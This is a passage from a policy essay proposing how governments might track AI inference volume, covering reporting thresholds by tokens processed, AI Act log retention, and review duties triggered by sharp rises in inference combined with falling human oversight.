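The easiest reform would be for developers to add each model's annual token count to the documents they already send the Commission. But this would leave out every model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, as well as companies and ministries that run somebody else's model. The welfare ministry's use of gpt-oss-120b would be missing for both reasons.

Reporting requirements would be better based on how much inference an organization runs. A law might require a report from anyone who processes more than, say, 100 billion tokens a day. The Digital Services Act takes a similar approach, requiring platforms to publish their user numbers whether or not they are near the threshold.

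Regulators couldn't find these operators by looking for large data centres. Running 100 billion tokens a day through gpt-oss-120b takes about 10²¹ FLOP a day, which 20 H100s could perform at 30% of their peak speed, or 120 at 5%. The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110 applied only to sites hundreds of times larger. Cloud providers could identify many of the smaller operators from usage logs they already keep.

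Some of the information on decisions may already exist. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require the system's logs to be kept for at least six months. Once those rules apply, a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers should be able to count the assessments, and that count would be more useful than its token total.

The Commission may be reluctant to add another reporting duty soon. LexisNexis reports that the Commission gave low priority in 2026 to further rules on energy reporting, even though energy use is simpler to measure than inference. Like a tax office, the AI Act's regulator might also be the wrong recipient for inference statistics, because a company that could be fined 3% of its turnover has good reason to be guarded about what it sends.

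### What a threshold on a national total could trigger

The law can place duties on the developer of a model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute because that developer is responsible for passing it, but nobody is responsible in the same way for a national inference total. If 400 companies each raised their use of AI by a quarter, they could together push the total over a limit without any of them doing anything unusual. A cap would then restrict whoever wanted tokens next, perhaps a hospital that needed them for discharge notes, while people who had been making video clips all year could continue.

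It makes more sense for an aggregate threshold to place a duty on a public body. Britain does this with inflation, another total that no single firm controls. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank intends to do. A government could similarly be required to explain to parliament a sharp rise in inference, including which industries it came from and whether people were still checking the results. Crossing the threshold could also release money for surveys and audits that are too expensive to run all the time.

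The threshold would need careful design. If Google's and OpenAI's totals kept growing at recent rates, a rule requiring a review whenever inference doubled would trigger two or three reviews a year, and officials would soon treat them as a formality. A fixed level would go out of date as quickly as the EU's training threshold has. A departure from the recent trend would be more informative, although a new video service could cause one as easily as a sharp rise in delegation.

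Combining inference with a measure of human involvement would reduce such false alarms. For example, if a benefits agency's inference tripled in a year while the staff time spent on each claim fell by half, an outside auditor could be required to test, before the agency extended the system, whether its reviewers still caught planted errors. At this level a specific body is again responsible, because the agency chose both changes and can reverse them. Some reviews should also take place at fixed intervals regardless of total inference, since people can lose influence while inference stays flat.
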